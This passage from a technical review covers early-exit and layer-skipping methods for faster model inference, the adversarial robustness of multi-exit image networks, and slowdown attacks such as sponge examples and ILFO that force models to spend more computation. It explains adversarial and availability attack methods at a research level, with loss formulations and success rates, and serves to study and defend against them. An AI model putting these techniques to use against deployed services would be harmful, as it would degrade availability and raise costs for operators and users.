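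Nearly every token then passes through nearly every layer, so the system saves hardly any FLOPs. It can still save time, because a layer that spends most of its running time loading weights can process two tokens almost as quickly as one. Shen and Zou found that this approach was inefficient for long texts unless the software could spread the extra work over several GPUs.

### Drafting with the first layers

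*LayerSkip* (2024) uses the early layers to draft tokens and the remaining layers to check them. It first trains the model to make better early predictions by dropping layers at random, the later ones more often, and adding a loss for predictions from intermediate layers. All the exits share one classifier, so the finished model needs no extra parts.

With an exit after layer 8 of 32, generation could then work as follows:

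1. The first eight layers draft four tokens, one after another.
2. The first eight layers process the last draft, and the other 24 layers then process all the waiting positions together.
3. The model keeps the drafts that match its full-depth choices, up to the first mismatch.
4. It replaces the mismatched token with its own choice, or adds one more token if all the drafts matched, and starts again.

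The deep layers fill in the missing keys and values as they check the drafts. If the model always picks its most likely token, drafting with early exits affects the speed but not the text, apart from differences caused by rounding. The special training may still have changed the model itself.

Liu, Alexander and colleagues give a formula that shows when drafting pays. If reading weights determines the time, each draft has a probability a of passing the check, and the early layers make up a fraction r of the model, then a cycle of k − 1 drafts gives a speedup of

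S = (1 − aᵏ) / (1 − a) · 1 / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

The first factor is the expected number of tokens per cycle, and 1 + (k − 1) · r is the work per cycle, measured in full passes through the model. With four draft tokens, r = 0.25 and a = 0.8, a cycle yields 3.36 tokens for the work of two passes, a speedup of 1.68. With a = 0.5, it yields 1.94 tokens, so drafting is slightly slower than ordinary generation.

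*LayerSkip* reports speedups of up to 2.16× on news summaries, 1.82× on coding and 2.0× on turning requests into structured commands. As with postponed layers, these are savings in time, and the number of FLOPs can even rise because the model discards its work on rejected drafts.

### Whether newer models leave less to skip

*SpecEE* (2025) uses a small additional model to narrow down what its exit predictor has to consider. It reports speedups of 2.25 times on a cloud server and 2.43 times on a personal computer, both for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023.

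Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked whether later models can skip as many layers as earlier ones. An oracle compared each layer's scores for the whole vocabulary with the last layer's, and stopped the model once the two were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than about five points of accuracy. MMLU consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

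| Model | Released | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2025 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Even the best of these results would speed up a model by less than 8%. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations are less suited to early exit. The fall from Llama 2 to Llama 3 supports this, but Qwen3 skipped slightly more than Qwen2, and GPT-OSS, one of the newest models, has the highest figures. They also conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, suit early exit less than dense models, but GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model. They tested only 100 questions from each dataset, so a five-point change in accuracy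 could be due to chance.

Their evidence on training is more consistent. Across Pythia-12B's published pre-training checkpoints, the middle layers became less like the last layer over time. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the output also stabilized at a later layer than in the base version. Larger models generally had more layers that could be skipped.

The models in the table were not trained for early exit, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such training could help. It seems to matter a great deal. Shen and Zou attached trained exit layers to Llama-3.2-1B and let each token exit at the first layer whose prediction matched the final layer's. On GSM8K, this could have made the model 3.3 times as fast with a 6% drop in accuracy, if deciding when to exit and handling missing keys and values had taken no time.

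That overhead removed much of the gain. When Shen and Zou timed hiding tokens, SkipDecode's rule, copying, and later computation on the same model at matched accuracy, none came close to the theoretical speedup. Copying was slower than SkipDecode's rule, and hiding tokens made the model use more layers to make up for the lost context.

In River-LLM, a token that exits early continues through copies of the remaining layers that use 4-bit weights. These copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the original layers and produce nearly the same keys and values. With one request at a time, River-LLM was 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the original models in elapsed time, across four models and three tasks.

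Most of that speedup comes from quantisation, a static method. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with two ways of reducing the weights to 4 bits, HQQ and AWQ:

| Version | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.3 | 78.2 |
| River-LLM with HQQ | 45.0 | 74.4 |
| All layers in 4 bits, HQQ | 47.5 | 69.8 |
| River-LLM with AWQ | 46.9 | 77.3 |
| All layers in 4 bits, AWQ | 48.1 | 76.2 |

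The fully quantised models were slightly faster than River-LLM. Keeping the first few layers at full precision recovered 4.6 points of accuracy with HQQ but only 1.1 with AWQ, so the adaptive part matters less when the quantisation is better.

### Serving many requests at once

River-LLM's speeds are for a single request, while commercial servers generate text for dozens or hundreds together. For one request, if a fraction p of the tokens exit after a fraction r of the layers, and reading weights determines the time, the speedup is

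G = 1 / (1 − p · (1 − r))

If a token exits early with probability p, after using a fraction r of the full model's computation, the average computation per token falls by a factor of 1/(1 − p + pr). With p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, this is 3.1. In a batch of N requests, the server can skip the deep layers only if all N tokens exit, which happens with probability pᴺ if the exits are independent. With p = 0.9, that is 19% for 16 requests and about 0.1% for 64.

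Making the whole batch follow one exit decision doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Alexander and colleagues tried this with 64 requests on LayerSkip's version of Llama-2-13B, setting the threshold so that about half the tokens would exit early.

| Rule | Tokens exiting, GSM8K / BBH | Accuracy, GSM8K / BBH |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | – | 26.4 / 46.8 |
| Each request processed alone | 50.7% / 50.1% | 21.6 / 43.0 |
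| Exit only if every token is ready | 0.5% / 0.1% | 25.2 / 46.2 |
| Exit if more than half are ready | 83.5% / 91.9% | 3.2 / 13.2 |
| DREX | 53% / 50% | 20.8 / 44.0 |

The model almost never exits early if every token must be ready first. Letting a majority of tokens decide forces the others to exit before they are ready, and their errors carry over into the rest of the text.

DREX applies the exit test to each token separately. Tokens that need the deep layers wait at the exit, and every few steps the server runs those layers on all the waiting tokens together. A waiting request can pause, or it can continue from the exit's prediction, which the next deep pass checks, as in LayerSkip. When Liu, Alexander and colleagues simulated exits for 90% of tokens at a quarter of the depth, with 40% of the predictions correct, DREX made Llama-2-70B 2.2 times as fast. Skipping the deep layers separately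 for each token within a step gained at most 7%.

With real exits, the results depended on the task. On news summaries, DREX ran LayerSkip models 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, and their summaries scored within 1.4 points of the full model's on ROUGE-2, another overlap score. When continuing passages from books, the two larger models ran 1.11 to 1.49 times as fast, and the 8-billion-parameter model ran 0.96 to 1.28 times as fast. On GSM8K, early exit itself lowered accuracy by up to 33 points, depending on the model and threshold, before DREX had any effect. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the longest pauses between tokens also grew to as much as 2.64 times their usual length.

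Drafting is the main alternative to skipping layers. EAGLE adds a small drafting component to a model and checks every draft at full depth. On summaries, DREX's speedups were 9–63% larger than EAGLE's when the batch filled the GPU's memory, but EAGLE was faster with 16 requests. EAGLE was also faster on the book passages for the two larger models. In large batches, arithmetic starts to limit the GPU, so checking drafts takes longer and skipping layers saves the most time.

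Da and colleagues note that layer-skipping models usually come with their own research code and don't work with modern serving software. Their system, vSkipper, modifies SGLang, a widely used serving program, just as DREX modifies vLLM, another serving program. vSkipper groups the tokens that run a layer separately from those that skip it, and still stores a key and a value for every layer a token skips. It turns skipping off when the expected saving is smaller than the overhead.

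This turned FlexiDepth's slowdown into a speedup. Near the highest load the ordinary server could handle, the average request on Llama-3-8B finished 36.8% sooner on GSM8K and 13.6% sooner on BBH. Much of this came from shorter queues, which shrink quickly when a nearly full server becomes a little faster. Under overload, the server completed only 11.3% more requests per second on GSM8K and 7.4% more on BBH. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, neither the average request time near full load nor the throughput changed clearly.

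Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 74.0% on GSM8K and from 67.9% to 59.5% on BBH. Almost all of the loss came from FlexiDepth's training and skipping, not the serving software. Results on newer models were weaker. Qwen3-8B finished requests 6.6% sooner but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B skipped too few layers to become faster and still lost 3.0 points. By comparison, in Shen and Zou's test, reducing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with AWQ made it 1.9 times as fast and lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 2.0 points, but they ran one request at a time, when smaller weights help the most.

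## The "triple wins" networks: exits, accuracy and resistance to misclassification

Exit classifiers can affect a model's resistance to attack as well as its speed. PABEE, which stops once several classifiers agree, gave fewer wrong answers than plain ALBERT when an attacker swapped words. In *Triple Wins*, Hu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in image classifiers, asking whether one network could be accurate on clean images, resist adversarial images and use less computation than an ordinary network.

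### Why the three goals seemed to conflict

To resist attack, a network has to label correctly both an image and every slightly altered version of it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them a little, so the number of possible versions is enormous. The network has to keep its boundaries between classes away from all these versions.

Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a network needs more training data, a larger size or both to be accurate and also resistant to misclassification. A larger network would need more computation for every image.

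Their solution was to keep the full network and use all of it only on some images. Robust Dynamic Inference Networks (RDI-Nets) are standard image networks with exit classifiers attached to intermediate layers. They use the same entropy rule as BranchyNet, with a separate threshold for each exit. (Appendix C of the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, so that a network would stop when it was unsure. The main text gives the correct rule.)

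The training loss covers every exit and both kinds of image. If x is a clean image, x′ its altered version, y the correct label and fᵢ the output of exit i, its basic form is

L = Σᵢ [ ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) + ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y) ]

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. As in BranchyNet, the exits and shared layers train together. The developer still has to decide how to produce x′, because an alteration that fools one exit may not fool another.

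### Three ways to attack several exits

Attackers usually produce x′ with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how each colour value affects the loss and moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises it. If a value passes the limit, the attacker brings it back to the limit. The attacker then repeats the process, often dozens of times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one large step.

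With a single output, there is only one loss to raise. For a network with N exits, Hu and colleagues defined three forms of attack:

- The single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit i: x′ᵢ = argmax ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y).
- The average attack raises the mean loss over all the exits: x′ = argmax (1/N) Σⱼ ℓ(fⱼ(x′), y).
- The max-average attack first runs the single attack on every exit in turn. It then keeps whichever of the N altered images has the highest mean loss over all the exits.

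Each search stays within the limit on how far the colour values can move. Suppose that a network has three exits and the single attacks on one image produce these losses:

| Attack aimed at | Loss at exit 1 | Loss at exit 2 | Loss at exit 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Exit 2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Exit 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The max-average attack keeps the image from the second row. If the search were perfect, the average attack would always find an image with a mean loss at least as high, because it can choose any permitted image, not just these three. But real searches can get stuck before they reach the maximum.

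A developer can use any of the three attacks for adversarial training.

### Defending the last exit is not enough

Adversarial training for a network without exits uses images altered to fool its final output. Hu and colleagues applied this method to RDI-ResNet38, a 38-layer network with added exits, by training only on images altered to fool the last exit. The network's worst-case accuracy was 5.58%, below the about 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. Training on max-average images raised it to 43.32%.

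Training on images that fool the last exit fails as a defence because an attacker can target an earlier exit. If that exit gives a confident wrong answer, the network stops there and the well-defended last exit never processes the image. The training may do little to protect the earlier exits, because images that fool the last exit often don't fool them.

*NEO-KD* (2023), which proposes an improved training method, measured how far attacks carry over between exits. The test used a seven-exit network on CIFAR-100, which had undergone adversarial training on max-average images, and included only clean images that all seven exits classified correctly. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded at three of the exits:

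| Attack aimed at | Exit 1 | Exit 4 | Exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 81.6 | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| Exit 4 | 27.3 | 73.3 | 23.4 |
| Exit 7 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 80.0 |

Images altered to fool exit 7 fooled it four times in five, but they fooled exit 1 only about one time in six. Training only on such images would therefore give exit 1 few examples that are hard for it to classify.

In NEO-KD's tests, the average attack did more damage than the max-average attack, but the max-average attack produced better training images. A three-exit network trained with Hu and colleagues' method averaged 40.0% accuracy across its exits on CIFAR-10 under the average attack and 45.9% under the max-average attack. On CIFAR-100, the NEO-KD method scored 22.9% under the average attack when trained on max-average images, compared with 15.6% when trained on average-attack images.

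### How large the wins are

Hu and colleagues compared each RDI-Net with the same network without exits, after adversarial training of both. On CIFAR-10, the results for ResNet38 were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet38 with adversarial training | 83.62% | 42.29% |
| RDI-ResNet38 with max-average training | 83.79% | 43.32% |

RDI-ResNet38 also used 27.2% less computation, a 1.37-fold speedup in FLOPs. The paper's abstract claims savings of "over 30%", which this network did not reach.

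The gains in accuracy are small. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the clean scores differ by 17 images and the scores under attack by 103, or 1.03 points. With accuracies near 43%, the choice of test images alone could give the difference under attack a standard error of up to about 0.7 points, and retraining the networks from different random starting weights could change it further. For MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, accuracy under attack rose by 0.07 points, or seven images.

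There is therefore good evidence that exits can reduce computation without lowering accuracy or resistance to misclassification, but weak evidence that they improve either. Matching the defended network with about a quarter less computation is still useful, but both versions of ResNet38 misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

The defence also appears to greatly reduce the saving. The undefended version of RDI-ResNet38 saved 62.96% in the main results, more than twice as much as the defended one. Adversarial training usually makes networks less confident, so fewer images have low enough entropy to leave early. Attacked images may also explain part of the difference, because they could leave an undefended network early with wrong answers.

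### Are the exits an ensemble?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by comparing a multi-exit network to an ensemble, a group of models that share a task. Ensembles can be more accurate than single models and harder to attack, because a change that fools one member may not fool the rest. In a multi-exit network, each exit and the layers below it form a model. These models share most of their layers, so they need much less computation than separate networks, but sharing also makes them more alike.

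Hu and colleagues also argue that their results are compatible with the need for large models. Some images, both clean and altered, still need the full network. Others can exit early, which reduces average computation without shrinking the model available for hard images.

The comparison with an ensemble has a weakness, because an RDI-Net returns the answer of the first exit with low enough entropy, so one confident mistake is enough to fool it. An ordinary ensemble combines its members' predictions, so an attacker usually has to fool several of them. Any benefit from an RDI-Net's other exits must come from training, where their losses shape the layers that the exits share.

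NEO-KD's measurements partly support the explanation. Attacks succeeded at the exit they targeted in 73% to 82% of cases, and at other exits in 23.7% on average, so the exits do differ. But neighbouring exits were more alike, and 41.7% of images altered to fool exit 6 also fooled exit 7. An attacker can also avoid relying on transfer between exits by using the average attack, which searches for a single change that raises the loss at all exits.

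If differences between exits provide the protection, larger differences should increase it. NEO-KD tests this with two additions to the training loss. The first compares an exit's output on an altered image with the average output of that exit and its neighbours on the clean image. The second trains the exits to spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes. If there are four classes and class 1 is correct, the first exit might learn to divide its probability between classes 1 and 2, the second between 1 and 3, and the third between 1 and 4.

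Together, these additions reduced the average transfer to other exits from 23.7% to 20.1%. Under the average attack, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 44.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 30.0% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the first addition, which gives the exits a better target for the right answer, raised accuracy to 41.0% on its own. The second, which makes the exits disagree about wrong answers, lowered accuracy to 39.0% on its own and helped only in combination with the first.

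Self-distillation, by contrast, made attacks transfer more between exits. When all the exits learned from the last one, attacks carried over to other exits in 33.4% of cases. On CIFAR-100, self-distillation also lowered the average accuracy under the max-average attack from 27.1% to 24.3%. FastBERT's exit classifiers all learn from one teacher too, so they might share more weaknesses than exits that learn from labels. However, FastBERT processes text, freezes its shared layers and does not train on attacked inputs, so the effect may differ.

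Later exits did not always resist attacks better. In the CIFAR-100 network without distillation, accuracy under the max-average attack was 28.0% at exit 1 and 24.8% at exit 7. NEO-KD attributes this to the attack, which tended to select images aimed at later exits because they had the highest total loss. Letting such an image continue through the network takes more computation and may make the answer worse.

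NEO-KD compares only multi-exit networks with each other, so its results show how to train the exits but not whether adding exits makes a network more resistant.

### Comparing networks with and without exits

Haque and Yang (2023) compared early-exit and static versions of VGG-16, ResNet56 and MobileNet in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*. They first tested black-box attacks in which the attacker sends images to the target, trains a surrogate model on its outputs, alters images to fool the surrogate and tries them on the target. Attacks from a static surrogate on an early-exit target succeeded less often than attacks from an early-exit surrogate on a static target.

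Haque and Yang conclude that early-exit networks are more robust, but their comparison changes the surrogate and the target at the same time. The difference could mean that early-exit networks are harder to fool, or that images generated using them are more effective at fooling other networks. Testing the same surrogate against both kinds of target would separate these explanations.

Their white-box results are less favourable to exits. They altered images to change the final answer of a static network, then gave those images to the early-exit version. The first exit's answer also changed in more than 77% of cases. The networks apparently had no adversarial training, so this does not contradict NEO-KD's lower transfer rates, but it suggests that exits alone offer little protection.

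Exits can also create mistakes that a static network would not make. Haque and Yang designed an attack that changes the answer at every early exit and leaves the final one as it was. For an image whose original label is p, the attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (α · L₁ + L₂)

Here δ is the change to the image, and c and α are weights. L₁ is lower when the last exit strongly prefers p to the other classes, and L₂ is lower when the exits give p little probability. The attack succeeded on at least 81% of images in four of six tests, but on only 35% for VGG-16 and 11% for MobileNet on CIFAR-10.

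If the original label was correct, the full network still classifies such an image correctly, but the adaptive version gets it wrong if it stops at any early exit. Haque and Yang found that the attack worked less well where exits were close together, since it is difficult to change one exit's answer without changing the next. Close dependence between exits therefore makes them more resistant to this attack, although it also helps ordinary attacks spread between them. The attack limits the change to the image only through the ‖δ‖ term and sets no fixed maximum, so its success rates are not comparable with those in *Triple Wins*.

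The way researchers adapt an attack to several exits can make a network look more resistant than it is. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, is normally stronger than PGD. Yet in NEO-KD's CIFAR-100 test, plain adversarial training scored 38.0% under AutoAttack and only 18.1% under a 100-step PGD attack on the average loss. The adapted AutoAttack counted an image as fooled only if every exit was wrong, so a change that fooled six of the seven exits counted as a failure. (The paper also prints identical scores for its own method under AutoAttack and another attack, Carlini–Wagner, down to the last digit at all seven exits. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

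### Skipping parts of a vision transformer

*MIA-Former* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) extended the claim of a triple win to vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and process them much as BERT processes tokens. It uses a small controller rather than early exits. Before each block of the network, the controller determines whether to skip that block. If the block runs, the controller can still leave out some patches and some attention heads, which are the parallel parts of self-attention.

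Training takes three stages. The controller first learns to skip nothing, so the model starts out identical to the original. The developer then trains the model and controller together on a loss that combines classification error and computation. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards the controller for correct answers that use fewer FLOPs than a target.

Yu and colleagues applied MIA-Former to DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, and tested it on ImageNet. It used 26.1% fewer FLOPs than the original model with similar clean accuracy, and scored up to 2.4 points higher under PGD attacks and 3.0 points higher under FGSM attacks. They attribute the gain to an ensemble effect, because different images use different parts of the model.

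The PGD attack was very weak, since it could change each value by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the limit in *Triple Wins*. The controller may also have hindered the attack, because it rounds each decision to 0 or 1, and a rounded value usually stays the same when its input changes slightly. Unless the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, the attacker can learn little from the gradients about how to change what the model skips.

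The training of the controller had a larger effect than the reported gain over DeiT-Small. For the last stage, Yu and colleagues kept some of the controller's existing weights and reset the others. These are the results at a target of 3.4 billion FLOPs, compared with 4.6 billion for the original model:

| Controller weights kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
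| 75% | 79.9% | 19.8% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 15.7% |
| Controller from the earlier stage | 79.9% | 14.2% |

The published model keeps 75% of the weights. If these scores come from the same PGD test as the 2.4-point gain, the original DeiT-Small scored about 17%, and the last two versions in the table were easier to fool than the original. DynamicViT, an earlier system that leaves out only patches, also became less resistant to both attacks. Adaptive computation alone therefore does not explain MIA-Former's result.

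More recent work sometimes uses "adversarial training" for a different goal. In *FREE*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) train each exit of a model that processes images and text to produce vectors that a second classifier cannot distinguish from those of the final layer. They do not train the model on attacked images. They report a speedup of more than 1.51 times and better robustness because the model overthinks less.

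None of these later experiments repeats Hu and colleagues' central comparison between adversarially trained networks with and without exits. The small differences in *Triple Wins* therefore remain the most direct evidence on whether exits improve resistance.

### Wrong answers and extra computation

The three attacks in *Triple Wins* aim to make the network give wrong answers. An attacker could instead try to make the network use more layers while leaving the answer correct. These two aims can require opposite changes to the input.

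Suppose an exit chooses among ten classes. For one altered image, the exit gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The loss is 6.8, but the entropy is only 0.08, so the network probably stops there. For a second altered image, the exit gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1. The loss is only 2.3, but the entropy is at its maximum, which is also 2.3, so the image continues to the next layers. An attacker who wants errors prefers the first image, while one who wants to waste computation prefers the second. Training on images of the first kind does not directly prepare the network for the second.

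The results in *Triple Wins* hint that altered images can affect the amount of computation. The undefended network's average computational saving is 62.96% in the main table, which uses PGD, but 17.21% in the table for FGSM. If both tables describe the same trained network with the same thresholds, at least one average must include attacked images, because the choice of attack could not change an average over clean images alone. In that case, the FGSM images probably passed through many more layers than the PGD images. If the network or thresholds differed, the difference in savings is not evidence of the attacks' effects.

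Haque and Yang's results make the first explanation plausible. In direct attacks on the static version of a network, their FGSM images delayed exits more on average than their PGD images did. PGD's repeated steps tend to produce a confident wrong answer, while FGSM's single step more often leaves the exits with low confidence. The FGSM images made VGG-16 and MobileNet stop more than one exit later in 25% to 37% of cases on CIFAR-10 and in over 45% on CIFAR-100. Haque and Yang still judged the overall increase in computation to be small, but these attacks were not designed to increase it.

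Attacks designed to increase computation do much more damage. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that DeepSloth, an attack on multi-exit image networks, reduces their use of early exits by 90% to 100%. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) describes the same weakness in transformers that skip patches. The amount of computation depends on values that vary smoothly with the image, so small pixel changes can gradually push the model towards using all its layers without changing the label.

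## How a variable cost becomes an attack surface

Early exits lower a model's average cost, but they also give people outside the organisation that runs the model some control over its costs. The argument has four steps:

1. An adaptive model spends more computation on some inputs than on others of the same length.
2. Outsiders write many of the inputs, such as product reviews or questions to a website.
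3. The operator buys enough hardware for the average input, plus a margin, because that is how early exits save money on servers.
4. An outsider who sends enough expensive inputs can therefore push the total cost above what the operator planned for.

The argument does not apply to a static model such as BERT-of-Theseus, which does the same amount of computation for every text of a given length. It is also weaker if only the operator's own staff write the inputs. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping enough servers to run every text through all the layers, but then early exits reduce electricity use and waiting time without reducing the number of servers needed.

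Early exits share this weakness with other optimisations. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) call the difference between a system's average and worst-case energy use the energy gap, and argue that optimisations tend to widen it. They cite as a precedent Spectre, an attack on processors that save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed.

### Who pays and what an attacker needs

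The US standards agency NIST divides attacks on machine learning by whether they violate integrity, availability or confidentiality. Making a model give wrong answers violates its integrity, while slowdown attacks violate availability, which means timely and reliable access to the system. When Shumailov and colleagues wrote their paper, NIST's draft on the subject mentioned availability but gave no examples of attacks on it.

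*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* compares slowdown attacks with ordinary denial of service, in which an attacker floods a server with requests. A slowdown attack can use a single well-formed input of normal size, so limits on the number and size of requests may not stop it. The closest older equivalents are attacks that send a program inputs that its algorithm processes very slowly.

The harm depends on where the model runs:

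- On a shared service, the provider pays for the extra computation and other customers wait longer. Shumailov and colleagues note that providers can price a service per query because they know the average cost of one.
- On a phone or a sensor, the extra computation drains the battery.
- In a system with deadlines, such as a car that has to recognise pedestrians, a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful.

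A slower model does not always make the whole system fail. If a classifier accounts for 10 of the 200 milliseconds a website takes to respond, tripling the classifier's time makes the response only 10% slower. The survey lists other factors that affect the outcome, including how much spare time the system has, whether it already cuts off long computations, whether delays build up in a queue, and what it does when an answer is late.

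An attacker first needs a way to supply the input. Anyone can submit text to a public text service, and it does not have to resemble anyone else's. An attacker who alters other people's inputs, for example through a compromised camera, has to keep the changes small enough to escape notice.

The attacker also needs a way to find inputs that take a lot of time or energy to process. Shumailov and colleagues consider three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters. An interactive black-box attacker can only send queries and measure the time or energy they take. These measurements are useful against an early-exit model because a slower response suggests that the text passed through more layers. A blind attacker cannot measure anything and has to reuse inputs that slowed down another model.

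Finally, the attack isn't worth the effort if finding an input that slows the model takes more computation than the input wastes, unless the same input works repeatedly or the attacker has much more computing power to spare than the victim.

### The most that early exits can lose

A slowdown attack on an early-exit model can at most force an input through every layer. In FastBERT, a text that never satisfies the exit rule uses about 22,270 million FLOPs for its twelve layers and twelve classifiers, 2% more than in plain BERT. An attacker can therefore undo the entire reduction in computation from early exits, but can hardly make the model use more than plain BERT.

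Compared with what the operator has come to expect, however, the increase can be large. If C is the average cost of a text, then a text that never exits costs

M = 22,270 / C

times as much. These are the results for some of the averages that Liu and colleagues measured:

| Dataset and setting | Average cost (million FLOPs) | Cost of a text that never exits |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, Speed 0.1 | 21,005 | 1.06 times the average |
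| Book Review, Speed 0.1 | 13,613 | 1.6 times |
| Book Review, Speed 0.5 | 5,170 | 4.3 times |
| Book Review, Speed 0.8 | 3,012 | 7.4 times |
| DBpedia, Speed 0.1 | 2,060 | 10.8 times |

M is always about 2% larger than the speedup over BERT, so an attack can slow a model more if the model normally saves more computation. M cannot exceed 12, because every text uses at least one layer and one classifier. On the Amazon reviews, an attack can barely slow the model because ordinary texts already pass through nearly all the layers.

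These ratios are upper limits, which an attacker reaches only by preventing an exit at every one of the eleven student classifiers. In a two-class task at Speed 0.8, the higher class probability has to stay below 0.76 at every student, while at Speed 0.1 it only has to stay below 0.987. Higher Speed settings therefore allow a larger slowdown but also make exits harder to prevent.

### What this does to a server

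Most attackers control only part of a service's traffic. If ordinary texts use a layers on average, and a fraction f of all texts run through D layers instead, the new average is (1 − f) · a + f · D. The load rises by

f · (D / a − 1)

If a model uses an average of 4 layers per text and an attacker forces 10% of the texts through 12, the average rises to 4.8 layers, an increase of 20%. An operator with capacity for 50% more computation than normal could absorb the attack until it reached a quarter of the traffic.

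The same 10% does much more damage at a faster setting. On Book Review, it would raise the number of FLOPs by 6% at Speed 0.1 and by 64% at Speed 0.8. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shopping site with heavy holiday traffic. Raising the Speed threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 would let its servers handle about 4.5 times as many reviews, measured in FLOPs, but would leave the site most exposed when the servers had the least capacity to spare.

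Waiting times can rise faster than the load. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average time from arrival to answer is

T = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average processing time and ρ is the share of the time that the server is busy. If the server is busy 80% of the time, T is 5 times the processing time. When each text takes 20% more work on average, the server is busy 96% of the time, and T rises to 30 times the original processing time. A 20% increase in load has made the average wait six times as long.

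In a batch, an attacker's text can also delay other people's texts. With the layer and exit-test times from the earlier invented example, four reviews that exit after layers 2, 3, 3 and 3 would take about 3.4 milliseconds. If an attacker forces one of the last three to layer 12, the batch takes 11.0 milliseconds, more than three times as long, although the total number of layers run across the four reviews rises only from 11 to 20. With 16 texts per batch and 10% of the traffic under the attacker's control, 81% of batches would contain at least one of the attacker's texts. If most batches already contain a hard text, however, the attack adds little time because early exits were already saving little.

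An attacker may not need texts designed to prevent early exits. If ordinary texts use 4 layers on average, one text that runs through all 12 uses as much computation as three ordinary ones, so an attacker could have the same effect by sending three times as many ordinary requests. Slowdown attacks on early exits are therefore most useful when the operator limits or charges for requests, or when the attacker can only alter inputs that others send.

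### Sponge examples

Three papers from 2020 showed that attackers could target the resources a neural network uses as well as its answers. Shumailov and colleagues looked for inputs of a fixed size that made standard models without early exits use as much time and energy as possible. They named these inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy.

"Sponge Examples" identifies two reasons why inputs of the same size can take different amounts of energy. First, some chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy. Second, in language models, inputs with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. The rare word "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 letters and becomes four tokens, but a version with one wrong letter becomes seven, because the vocabulary contains fewer of its pieces. In models that write text, the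 length of the output can vary too.

Shumailov and colleagues found sponge examples with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the slowest or most energy-intensive inputs found so far. The algorithm can score inputs by measured time or energy, so it doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

Sponge examples affected some types of model much more than others. On English-to-German and English-to-Russian translation, sponge examples of 15 characters used 26 to 31 times as much energy on a GPU as natural text of the same size. The BERT variant RoBERTa used 2.2 times as much energy on 50-character inputs from MNLI and took 1.3 times as long. On images, energy use rose by 1% to 3%, and only on a simulated chip that skips zeros.

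On MNLI, random strings raised RoBERTa's energy use by a factor of 1.95, almost as much as the inputs the algorithm found by searching, so an attacker could cause most of the increase there without any search. Even a static encoder's energy use therefore varies somewhat if the operator limits characters rather than tokens. The operator can remove that variation by limiting tokens instead, but a text can still pass through more layers of an early-exit model.

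Blind attacks, which used sponge examples made for one translation model against three others, were much weaker. They increased GPU time by factors of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 43 when the attacker knew the target's parameters.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator. They sent about 200,000 paid queries, and the slowest 50-character inputs raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

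The 6,000-fold slowdown depends on a very low baseline of 1 millisecond, Azure's typical response time. Natural sentences took 53 to 253 milliseconds on the researchers' own GPU, so the Azure baseline may partly reflect cached answers to earlier queries, as the researchers suspected. Six seconds is still a slow response to a 50-character input.

The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft, and together they added sponge examples to the AI security threat framework run by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack. The Azure test shows that a commercial service was vulnerable, but it was a research experiment on a translator, not a criminal attack or a test of an early-exit model.

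### Attacks on networks that skip layers

Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) describe *ILFO* as the first attempt to attack the energy use of networks that adapt their computation to the input. The networks they attacked save computation on easy images by switching off some of their components. ILFO uses the outputs of intermediate layers to estimate how a change to the image will affect energy use. With very small changes, it restored up to 100% of the FLOPs that the networks had saved.

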